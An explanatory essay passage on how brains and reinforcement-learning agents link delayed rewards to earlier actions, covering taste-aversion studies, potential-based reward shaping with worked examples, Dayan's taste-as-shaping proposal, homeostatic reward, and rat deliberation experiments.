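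*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan et al., 2025) reports a more direct test. Mice drank grape Kool-Aid for the first time, and half an hour later the researchers made them ill with lithium chloride. After this one pairing, the mice avoided the drink. In recordings from the central amygdala, about a third of the neurons responded to the new flavour, and nearly all of these became less active once the mice stopped drinking. The mice therefore did not learn the link through flavour neurons staying active until the illness began. Instead, the sickness signal reactivated the flavour neurons half an hour later, with little effect on neurons that responded to water. The flavour neurons that the signal affected most also responded more strongly to the flavour at a later test.

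So a concept may not need to stay active throughout the wait, as long as the outcome reactivates it. This helps Byrnes's argument, because a cake that arrives on Monday is a good reminder of having ordered it. The brain still needs a way to tell which concepts to reactivate. Byrnes points to evidence that taste neurons stay chemically marked for several hours after firing. But the brain may have evolved special machinery for linking food with illness, and it may have no similar machinery for phone calls.

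Discounting is a more serious difficulty. Byrnes leaves it out of his circuit for simplicity, but with discounting a steady guess is no longer free of error, and the concept loses some value at every step of the wait. The low dopamine that Campbell and colleagues saw during steady stimulation suggests that the brain does discount in this way. For a single concept that is active for $n$ steps before a reward $R$, a slow learner would settle where the upward correction at the end balances all the downward ones:

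$$w = \frac{R}{1 + n(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $w$ is the value of the concept. Campbell and colleagues estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second, which is about 0.83 per 0.3-second step. A ten-minute trip to lunch has 2,000 such steps, so if lunch is worth 10, the concept "I am getting lunch" would have a value of about 0.03. Lasting concepts therefore solve the horizon problem only if the brain discounts much more slowly over long errands than that estimate suggests. The brain could do this by adapting its discount factor to how often rewards come.

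### Which concept gets the credit

At the first bite, the customer's active thoughts include the friend, the music and the paper plate as well as the cake. Byrnes's basic rule is that whatever thought is active when the correction arrives gets the credit. The circuit does this by default because the predictor can adjust connections only from its active inputs.

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, observed a version of this process in 15 mice. They sorted each mouse's spontaneous movements into about 34 types, picked one type, and stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons whenever it made that movement. After 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice were already making it more often. At first they also made more of the movements that resembled it, and more of the movements they had happened to make a few seconds before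 it. They narrowed down to the movement that triggered the stimulation only after more stimulations. If thoughts work the same way, one bite gives some credit to marzipan in general and perhaps to the party, and it takes more cakes to learn what deserves it.

Timing matters even within a fraction of a second. Suppose someone is walking down the street thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back. Unless the thought of the punch replaces the thought of the programme before the correction arrives, thinking about the programme will make them expect back pain. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets this order right. Machine learning also favours recent events. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) defines the recency heuristic as the assumption that events closer in time to a reward deserve more reinforcement. Eligibility traces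 apply it strictly, and all other widely used TD learning methods follow a weaker form of it.

The first good predictor of a reward also tends to keep the credit, because credit depends on prediction error. Suppose the customer has learned to expect 10 from this cake, and the next one arrives in a box with a gold ribbon. The cake is as good as ever, so the error is $10 - 10 = 0$ and the ribbon gets no credit. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If the ribbon had been there from the start, it would have shared the credit, so two people who have eaten the same cakes in a different order may end up wanting different things.

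Finally, some pairings are much easier to learn than others. *This Week's Citation Classic* (Seligman, 1980) describes a classic experiment in which John Garcia exposed rats to a light, a noise and a taste together, then made them ill with X-rays. The rats afterwards avoided the taste but not the light or the noise. With electric shocks, rats readily learn to freeze at a sound but not at a taste. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives input from the taste areas of the cortex and little or none from the areas for sight and hearing, so that only tastes can become linked to nausea.

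Novelty also affects which food gets blamed for an illness. When Zimmerman and colleagues' mice had drunk the Kool-Aid on four earlier days without harm, the illness did not make them avoid it. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), people who fall ill after a restaurant meal likewise tend to blame the dish they had never tried before, even if they know of other possible causes.

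These rules are usually helpful, but they sometimes pick the wrong cause. In 1966 Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, one of his favourite foods, and began vomiting about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him afterwards, and still did 13 years later, but he developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates. The sauce almost certainly didn't make him ill, since he found out that stomach flu was going around.

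Byrnes's example of the same kind of mistake is a date that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett went on as a graduate student, described in the BBC's *A new way to look at emotions*. She wasn't very attracted to the man, but over coffee her face flushed and her stomach churned, and she concluded that she might like him after all. She agreed to a second date, but an infection turned out to have caused her symptoms. This example fits less well than Seligman's, because she may only have misread how she felt that day, without acquiring a lasting preference.

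### Wanting requires a concept

The predictors receive their input from the world model, so credit can go only to something that the world model already represents. A person might enjoy hearing a pattern of sounds that they have never conceived of, but they can't want it in advance or plan to bring it about.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that someone who enjoys the affection of two kinds of cat would also enjoy that of a third kind, so in a sense they already like it. Byrnes replied that they would like it if the thought occurred to them, but until then they neither like nor dislike it. He compared this to asking someone whether they already liked their boyfriend a year before learning he existed. The reader accepted the point. The distinction matters for planning because a plan has to start from a thought.

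Once someone thinks of a new thing, they may want it without having tried it. Byrnes holds that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of the concepts in it. If "almond" has a valence of 3 for the customer and "cream cake" has 4, then an almond cream cake starts at about 7. This would explain how people can long for a first holiday. Another reader doubted that valences add up this way in general, and complained that Byrnes answered a counterexample by choosing different concepts that made the sum come out right. The complaint is fair, because the claim is very hard to test unless we can list a person's concepts independently.

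### Knowing that something is pleasant and being drawn to it

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels little when he imagines taking it. On his account, his world model contains this fact, but no override has ever trained his predictors on it, and hearsay has little effect on them. This would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it rather than by reading about it.

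Brain damage can separate these two kinds of learning, as Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) showed in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*. They showed or played patients certain sights or sounds along with a stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could report which sights or sounds came with the stimulus, but never developed a bodily reaction to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides acquired the bodily reactions but not the facts. A third patient, with damage to both structures, acquired neither. The study had only one patient of each kind, and it measured bodily reactions rather than valence, which Byrnes assigns mainly to a different part of the brain.

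Seligman's aversion also persisted even though he knew the sauce was harmless. He found this remarkable because, by his account, an ordinary conditioned response weakens when the signal is no longer expected to have its usual consequence. So knowledge can affect some conditioned responses, but it may have unusually little effect on those that link food with illness.

Direct experience does not always leave a lasting desire either. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) describes a 2004 experiment in which Friedbert Weiss and colleagues let rats press a lever for cocaine during a single two-hour session while white noise played. The researchers then turned off the noise and disconnected the drug until the rats had almost stopped pressing. When the noise came back, the rats pressed again, and it kept having this effect for up to a year, even though they got no more cocaine. Another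 group went through the same procedure with sweetened condensed milk. These rats had pressed the lever more in their one session, an average of 80 times compared with 43 for the cocaine group, but the noise did not get them to press again, either right away or three months later.

This is some evidence against the idea that one good slice of cake can create a goal that lasts two years, but it doesn't refute it. The rats had first learned that the lever no longer worked, and a background noise is a poor substitute for the concept of eating something. The rats may have liked condensed milk as much as ever. Byrnes also suspects that credit assignment continues when people recall an experience. If so, much of the effect that his story attributes to the first bite may have come from two years of fondly remembering the cake.

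## Reward shaping: when extra rewards help and when they mislead

Learned predictions are one way to connect a phone call with a cake that comes a week later. Another is to reward the agent along the way, for example with a point for looking up the bakery's number and another for dialling it. Engineers call this *reward shaping*. It can make learning much faster, but it can also produce an agent that collects the points and never gets the cake. The mathematics of when shaping helps and when it misleads also shows how a learned value can guide a present choice, and suggests what innate drives such as the taste for sugar might be for.

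### From a bowling pigeon to a circling bicycle

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. They rewarded anything the bird did that came a little closer to bowling than what it had done before. According to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001), the word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article on how to teach animals. A doubtful writer from LOOK magazine then brought Skinner a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner first paired the photographer's flash with cubes of beef, so that the flash became a reward. He put horizontal stripes on the wall, set off the flash when Agnes jumped high enough, and kept raising the required height until she ran up the wall, which took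 twenty minutes. Peterson thinks Skinner was also lucky, because Dalmatians love to jump and the stripes gave Agnes something to aim at.

Skinner kept raising the height Agnes had to jump, so a low jump that got her beef at first got her nothing later. If he had kept rewarding low jumps, she would have had little reason to jump higher. When machine learning researchers borrowed the idea in the 1990s, they often kept their extra rewards in place throughout training, and an agent could learn to keep collecting those rewards instead of completing the task.

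Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a similar failure in a racing game, where the agent circled instead of finishing the race.

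Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a road that has four positions in a row and then a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move forward along the road. A move forward now gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would get from reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the same round trip loses 2, and the agent does best to head for the goal.

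### Why a charge for going back makes shaping safe

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general form of this repair. The designer gives every state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that might express how close the state is to the goal. For each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

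where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. They proved that, whatever potential the designer picks, the policies that were optimal without the extra reward are exactly the ones that are optimal with it.

To see why, add up the extra rewards. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. The discounted total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

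Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same weight, added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum in which only the first and last terms remain. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero with $\gamma^n$, as long as the potentials are bounded. If it does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$.

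The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking as it was. This holds for every possible sequence of states, so it also holds for the average over sequences when chance plays a part. For any policy $\pi$, the value with shaping is

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The potential must be zero at final states, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose an episode can end with the customer eating a cake, which is worth 10, or looking at one through the shop window, which is worth nothing. The designer gives the window a potential of 20 because it is so close to the cake, and forgets to set it to zero when the episode ends there. Without discounting, the shaped total is $20 - \Phi(s_0)$ for looking and $10 - \Phi(s_0)$ for eating, so the agent learns to look. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision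 Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that, when episodes have a finite length, a value of zero at final states is the only requirement the potential has to meet.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that, without further information about how the environment works and what it rewards, no other form of extra reward comes with this guarantee (summarised in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, 2026). Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that they are.

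### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping amounts to a first guess. Imagine two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with its estimate for each state equal to that state's potential. Both learners then correct their estimates by the same amount at every step. The first learner's TD error shows why:

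$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = r + \gamma\left[V(s') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[V(s) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary TD error of a learner whose estimates are $V + \Phi$. Wiewiora's proof concerns Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each state. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the values of the available actions. Almost all common methods of choosing actions meet this condition.

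Safe shaping therefore helps an agent learn faster without changing its goal, and experience eventually corrects a bad guess. Ng and his colleagues tested this on a grid where every step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. The agent learned faster with this potential, and also with a potential half as large. In a harder version, where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it already had.

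A bad guess can still waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora points out that if the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly, because the agent keeps trying options it has not yet found to be worse than expected. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes work in which rewards based on distance to the goal left agents stuck in mazes, as can happen in a dead end separated from the goal by only a wall. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt got better results in 2024 by measuring the length of the shortest path instead of the simple distance.

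The designer of a software agent can usually choose between shaping rewards and starting values. Evolution can build in a reward for sweetness, but because of the interface problem, it can't give a starting value to a learned concept such as "I am eating this cake".

### Using value itself as the potential

Ng and his colleagues noted that the ideal potential is the optimal value $V^*$, the value of each state under the best policy. For the four-state cake chain with a discount factor of 0.9, this potential would be the chain's final values: 7.29 for the idle thought (A), 8.1 for the plan (B), 9 for the placed order (C) and 10 for the cake at the door (D).

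| Step | Ordinary reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B: make a plan | 0 | $0.9 \times 8.1 - 7.29 = 0$ | 0 |
| B to C: place the order | 0 | $0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$ | 0 |
| C to D: the cake arrives | 0 | $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$ | 0 |
| Eat the cake | 10 | $0 - 10 = -10$ | 0 |
| Give up at A for a state worth 0 | 0 | $0 - 7.29 = -7.29$ | −7.29 |
| Stay at B for another step | 0 | $0.9 \times 8.1 - 8.1 = -0.81$ | −0.81 |

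With shaping, every right step gives a reward of 0 and every wrong step gives less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice at A, even though the cake is three steps away. Without shaping, the same agent would get a reward of 0 for making a plan and 0 for giving up, and would have no reason to prefer either. A learned value lets a distant reward guide the present choice because the potential already accounts for everything that will follow, so the agent only has to compare neighbouring states.

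In general, the total for a step is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. It is never above zero (on average, where chance plays a part), because $V^*(s)$ is by definition the most that any action available in $s$ can be expected to bring. The total is also the TD error from the earlier learning rule, so a brain that has accurate predictions and broadcasts TD errors needs no extra mechanism to produce ideal shaping rewards.

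But knowing $V^*$ means having already solved the problem. When the potential is wrong, the theorem still guarantees that shaping won't mislead an agent that adds up its rewards to the end, but it doesn't guarantee this for one that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the customer gives a new biscuit shop a value of 9, when it has nothing she would enjoy. Leaving A for the shop gives a reward of $0.9 \times 9 - 7.29 = 0.81$, so a short-sighted agent goes. When it comes out with nothing, it loses the 9 again, or 8.1 after discounting. The total is $-7.29$, which matches the value lost by giving up on the cake. A far-sighted agent would have taken this later loss into account. Byrnes's planner moves from thought to thought by their predicted valence, so it is closer to the short-sighted agent, and its plans can be only as good as its predictions.

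Engineers who train current AI systems rarely know the true value either. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) studies programs that write proofs for a proof checker. An ideal potential would rise with each valid step of a proof and collapse at the first error, so the shaping reward would single out the mistake. Because the true value is unknown, the paper uses this potential only as a model of what a good signal should look like, without any guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly rewards language models for progress on website tasks, and acknowledges that the theorem may no longer apply.

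*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gets its potential from a model that can interpret images, and keeps improving the potential during training. A 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko allows the potential to change in this way. For the terms of the telescoping sum to cancel, the amount the agent gains on entering a state must equal the amount it loses on leaving, so the designer has to use the same version of the potential for both. How quickly a reward can change before the learner becomes unstable is still an open question, according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same question applies to a brain that uses its own predictions as a potential, since those predictions change with experience.

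### Level, change and reward on each visit

There are several easily confused ways to turn a state's value into a reward. Suppose the customer can place her order, cancel it and place it again as often as she likes. The plan is worth 8.1 and the placed order 9. We ignore discounting for now.

An agent that receives the *level* of value in every state it enters gets 8.1 for cancelling and 9 for ordering again, or 17.1 per round, so it never has a reason to let the cake arrive. A fixed bonus of 1 on each visit to "order placed" has the same effect more slowly, at 1 point per round. An agent that receives the *change* in value gains 0.9 when it orders and loses 0.9 when it cancels, so it gains nothing per round. If it lost nothing for cancelling, it could keep collecting reward by repeating the round, like the circling bicycle.

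Of these rewards, only the change in potential prevents an agent from accumulating reward by looping, and only if the agent loses reward when the potential falls as well as gaining it when the potential rises. A loop ends at the potential where it began, so the gains and losses cancel. An agent rewarded for the level, or given a bonus on each visit, has no losses to offset its gains and can keep collecting reward by looping.

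With discounting, a loop of $n$ steps that starts and ends at $s$ gives a total shaping reward of $(\gamma^n - 1)\,\Phi(s)$, which is positive if the potential is negative. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays forever in a state with a potential of $-10$ gets 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 10. But the theorem still holds, because any other course of action from that state also gets a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards.

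*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewards for the level of the potential $\Phi$ with rewards for its improvement. Rewarding the level makes sense when the agent should reach a good state and stay there, as when a robot has to hold a certain speed, but less sense when the task has to end, as with an errand.

Bonuses have become a practical concern now that language models write reward rules for other agents. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus for every step can make an agent drag out a task or avoid finishing it. A one-time bonus does not build up with each step, but it can still change which course of action is best. For example, a one-time bonus of 5 for placing an order could make it worth ordering a cake that nobody will eat.

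Brains seem to respond to changes in expected reward, since dopamine in Kim and colleagues' mice fell back to baseline when the virtual corridor froze. If dopamine had followed the level of expected reward, simply being near the water would have been rewarding.

### Taste as an early guess at nutrition

Sugar tastes good immediately, but the body gets the energy it needs only after digestion. An animal that learned from the energy alone would face the credit assignment problem at every meal. In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) proposes that the pleasure of taste is a shaping reward that solves this problem.

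Dayan builds on a distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues draw between "liking" and "wanting". Liking is the pleasure of a food, which researchers measure in animals from movements of the face and mouth. Wanting is how strongly the food attracts the animal. Liking depends on opioids and hardly on dopamine, while wanting depends heavily on dopamine. Dayan proposes that a food's nutritional value determines wanting in the long run, and that liking is an early estimate of that value.

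The potential rises from 0 to 1 when sweet food enters the mouth, stays at 1 during digestion, and returns to 0 when the gut detects the nutrients. The rise gives the learner an immediate reward of 1, and the later fall gives a reward of −1, which the nutritional reward of 1 offsets. Dayan simulated a learner that got food on 30 percent of trials and the nutritional reward about ten steps later. The learner learned the value of the starting situation much faster with the taste signal than without it. When the taste signal faded gradually during digestion, the learned value rose quickly, dipped for a couple of hundred trials, and then recovered.

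Dayan also simulated three flavours, two of which were misleading about nutrition. A very sweet flavour with no nutrition became attractive almost at once and then lost all its value. A nutritious flavour with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended up highest. A moderately sweet flavour with matching nutrition gained value quickly and kept it. In Dayan's account, liking gives wanting an early boost that is later taken back. He knows of no experiment that has compared these three cases.

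Some of the evidence he reviews fits the idea that taste supplies the first guess. In one study, sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, released as much dopamine in the ventral striatum as sugar did. But the guess has to last until digestion is over, and the animal has to keep track of which food it was about. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to link each pellet to its effect. Learning how nutritious a food is also changes how much animals want it far more than how much they like its taste, although researchers had expected the main change to be in liking.

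People who enjoy diet drinks for decades are another problem for the proposal, unless something else in the drink, such as caffeine, makes up for the missing calories. If Dayan is right, a low-calorie cake sweetened only with sucralose should eventually lose its appeal, however good the first slice was.

### Hunger as a running cost

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's needs. The body regulates quantities such as glucose and temperature, and each has a set point. The *drive* $D(s)$ measures how far the body is from its set points. Reward is the reduction in drive:

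$$r = D(s) - D(s')$$

A meal that lowers the drive from 10 to 4 is therefore worth 6. This looks like a shaping reward with the potential $\Phi = -D$, except that the discount factor is missing. The proper shaping reward would be $D(s) - \gamma D(s')$. Separating it out gives

$$D(s) - D(s') = \underbrace{D(s) - \gamma D(s')}_{\text{shaping}} - \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,D(s')}_{\text{running cost}}$$

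With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal's 6 points consist of a shaping reward of 6.4 minus a penalty of 0.4. By the theorem, the shaping reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the penalty alone determines it. The animal incurs a small penalty at every step for whatever need remains, so its goal is to spend as little time as possible in need. Relief speeds up its learning but doesn't change that goal.

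Keramati and Gutkin reach the same conclusion by adding up a sequence of discounted rewards. The total equals the initial drive minus $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of all later drives. With $\gamma = 1$, the second term disappears and only the first and last states count, so an animal would be indifferent between eating now and eating after a month of starvation. They take this as a reason why animals must discount the future. With discounting, a well-fed animal also gains nothing by making itself hungry to get more reward from its next meal. If $\gamma = 0.9$, going from a drive of 4 to 10 gives a reward of −6, and the meal that brings it back to 4 one step later is worth only 5.4 after discounting.

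Dayan suggests that evolution may have given animals no reward apart from shaping. The potential might be something like expected lifetime, and changes in it would be the only rewards. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem. If the ordinary reward is always zero, all policies are equally good, and proper shaping leaves them equally good, so the animal would have no reason to prefer food to starvation. Some ordinary reward has to remain, such as the running cost in Keramati and Gutkin's version.

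Their theory also depends on taste, because the body's need falls only long after the meal. They assume that the brain estimates the coming reduction from what it senses in the mouth. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, but the second never did, although water quenches thirst equally well by either route. Dayan gives the gut a larger role. He reviews experiments in which animals lick one substance while a tube delivers another into the stomach, and what reaches the stomach strongly influences what they later consume. Perhaps the results differ because these animals could associate the later signal from the gut with a flavour in the mouth, while McFarland's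 second group tasted nothing.

If reward depends on taste, food can also be too tasty. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a constant $T$ to the reward for every bite, regardless of need. Nothing later cancels this bonus, so the simulated animal overeats. When the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each bite supplies $K$ units, the animal behaves as if its set point were $T/(2K)$ units too high, or 2 units if $T = 4$ and $K = 1$. In Dayan's version, the gut would eventually correct the error, so the two accounts disagree about whether experience stops this overeating.

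Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. They leave social rewards and the attraction of novelty to future work.

### Rewards selected for fitness

Natural selection favours eating and drinking only insofar as they help an animal reproduce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward rules such a process would favour. They put a learning agent in a six-by-six grid with food and water in different corners, chosen at random for each lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers compared the fitness that agents reached under 3,240 different reward rules.

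The best rule penalised thirst, although thirst was not part of the definition of fitness. A hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every rule that beat the best purely fitness-based rule also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, and an extra 0.04 per step for thirst gave the best results. Some rules made water so attractive that agents drank often and ate too little.

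The simplest rule, which rewarded the agent for not being hungry and gave zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that it led to too little exploration. If most steps bring a small penalty, a starting estimate near zero is optimistic, so the agent keeps trying untried actions. Wiewiora's result implies that a designer could get a similar benefit from shaping.

In a second experiment, each box held food that escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward rules penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this rule spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they ate well as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point.

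The reward rules captured facts that held in every lifetime, such as that water helps an agent to eat, while the learned values captured details that differed between lifetimes, such as which corner had the water. Byrnes draws much the same division between the Steering Subsystem and the Learning Subsystem.

Rewards like these do not have the form that the theorem requires. The agent is penalized at every step it spends thirsty, and it gets the small relief of a half-open box every time it opens one. These rewards work because the search fitted them to one kind of world. If the food never came, the agent would keep opening empty boxes for the rest of its life. If the designers had supplied the same hint as a potential, the agent would eventually have learned that the boxes were worthless.

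## From idle thought to placed order

By Monday morning, the customer's brain predicts something good whenever she thinks of a certain cake. She hasn't ordered it and doesn't yet intend to. In Byrnes's account, she goes from thinking about the cake to ordering it because her brain produces thoughts one at a time, rates each one, and keeps the better ones.

### Keep or replace

When the customer thinks "I could have that cake again", her learned predictors score the thought and her hardwired circuits assign it a final valence. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger and brings up follow-up thoughts. If it is negative, the cortex tries a different thought.

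On Monday morning there is no cake to taste, so the hardwired circuits are in defer-to-predictor mode and the final valence equals the predictor's guess. (Byrnes suspects that real circuits often average the guess with a calculation of their own.) The innate taste for sugar therefore influences the phone call only through the predictor, which it trained at the party.

In Byrnes's model, the cortex also has to predict what the senses will report, so the customer can't just settle on the thought "I am eating this cake now", which would leave her no reason to phone anyone. Someone looking at an empty desk can't think that they are looking at a cat on it. They can imagine a cat there, but Byrnes counts that as a different thought. The customer can likewise imagine eating, but she can have the thought of actually eating only once she has a cake.

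### One option after another

Byrnes thinks that people and other vertebrates compare options largely by thinking of them one at a time. A thought like "I will go to the café" is a pattern of activity across most of the cortex, and "I will go to the gym" is a different pattern in many of the same neurons, so the brain can't hold both at once. He accepts that smaller patterns compete at the same time while a thought is forming.

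Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. It reaches a fork in the kelp with the thought "I am swimming left to my cave". When it sees the other path, it has a second thought, "I am swimming right to the reef", where it often feeds. If the second thought gets a lower valence, it fades, the first one returns, and the fish carries on with at most a slight twitch to the right. If the second thought gets a higher valence, it persists and the fish turns right. Byrnes suggests that this mechanism descends from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line, occasionally turns in a random direction, and turns less often while its surroundings are improving. It can do this without a list of options because it needs only a signal that things are getting better or worse.

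Some evidence comes from an experiment on rats that Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes it in detail. The experiment relies on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can use the firing of many such cells to work out which position the hippocampus is representing at a given moment, even if the rat is somewhere else. Johnson and Redish recorded 237 cells in three rats over four sessions, on two mazes. One maze had four T-junctions in a row, with food on the same side all day. The other had a single junction, where a low tone meant food on the left and a high tone meant food on the right.

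While the rats were running, the represented position mostly matched the real one. When they paused at the final junction, it moved ahead of them down one arm and then the other, but not both at once. These sweeps occurred about 0.6 times a second, lasted about 0.15 seconds each, and took up 9 percent of the time at the junction. Some went left while the rat was moving right, so they did not simply reflect the direction of movement. Similar sweeps occurred when a rat had taken the wrong arm and did not hear the expected sound.

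The sweeps also changed with practice. In the first maze, the rats' sweeps went down both arms on early laps. Then sweeps down the unrewarded arm became rarer, and eventually so did sweeps in general. In the second maze, where the correct arm varied from lap to lap, the sweeps kept going down both arms. We would expect this if rats consider an option only while they still have something to decide.

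Other results make this interpretation less certain. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that hippocampal activity alternated constantly between representing two upcoming paths, at 8 Hz. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point but did not seem to control directly which path they took. The alternation might be a way of scanning the surroundings, whether or not there is a choice to make. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, suggest that navigation may need a way to sample nearby space that doesn't depend on experience. The modelling paper *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics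 Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* attributes planning-like alternations to activity in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. But a fixed left-right rhythm would not by itself explain why sweeps down the unrewarded arm faded with practice, so Johnson's result is still the better evidence for deliberation, though it comes from only three animals.

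The sweeps are evidence that options come up in turn, but not that the brain evaluates them. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* describes a proposal in which the hippocampus predicts an outcome and the ventral striatum then evaluates it. Neurons in the ventral striatum respond both to rewards and to cues that predict them, which fits this role. But little is known about how an expectation becomes linked to a particular action. *The Road Not Taken* reports that reward-related activity in another region, the orbitofrontal cortex, rose after rats at a choice point had turned towards an arm, so this region may register a decision the rat has already made.

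Many of the sweeps stopped well short of the food. Johnson points out that they could still be useful if places along the way had acquired value of their own. In the same way, the customer doesn't have to imagine the whole week up to the first bite if the thought of a placed order already has some value.

### The ladder

Byrnes ranks the customer's possible thoughts by how "real" they are, from musing about cake to lifting the fork. All of them activate the concept of eating the cake. Recordings from single neurons suggest how a mere thought can trigger a prediction that the brain learned from a real cake. The Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) reports that researchers showed 16 patients 500 pictures of everyday objects while recording from nearly 1,000 neurons in a visual area. When the patients later imagined some of these objects, nearly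 half of the same neurons became active again.

The steps gain value through TD learning. Musing about something often comes just before considering how to get it, which often comes just before having a workable plan. Lifting the fork comes just before the taste, which triggers an override.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a slope. Suppose the bite is worth 10, and each thought either leads to the next rung or fades into a thought worth 0. Without discounting, the guessed value of each thought settles at the value of the next rung multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

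| Thought | Chance of leading to the next rung | Predicted valence |
|---|---|---|
| Musing about the cake | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Considering how to get it | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Having a workable plan | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Deciding to order | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Phoning the bakery | 0.9 | 9 |
| Lifting the fork | 1 | 10 |

Idle thoughts are worth little because they usually come to nothing. To tell apart the steps that lead from an idle thought to a placed order, the predictor needs some indication of how likely each thought is to be realized.

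The ladder also shows that the brain has to compare thoughts. All six thoughts have a positive valence, so if the rule were only to keep positive thoughts and drop negative ones, the customer could keep musing and never order. She has to prefer the thought with the higher valence, as the fish does. Byrnes says that each step along the ladder immediately raises valence, which helps the new thought displace the old one, and that each step back lowers it.

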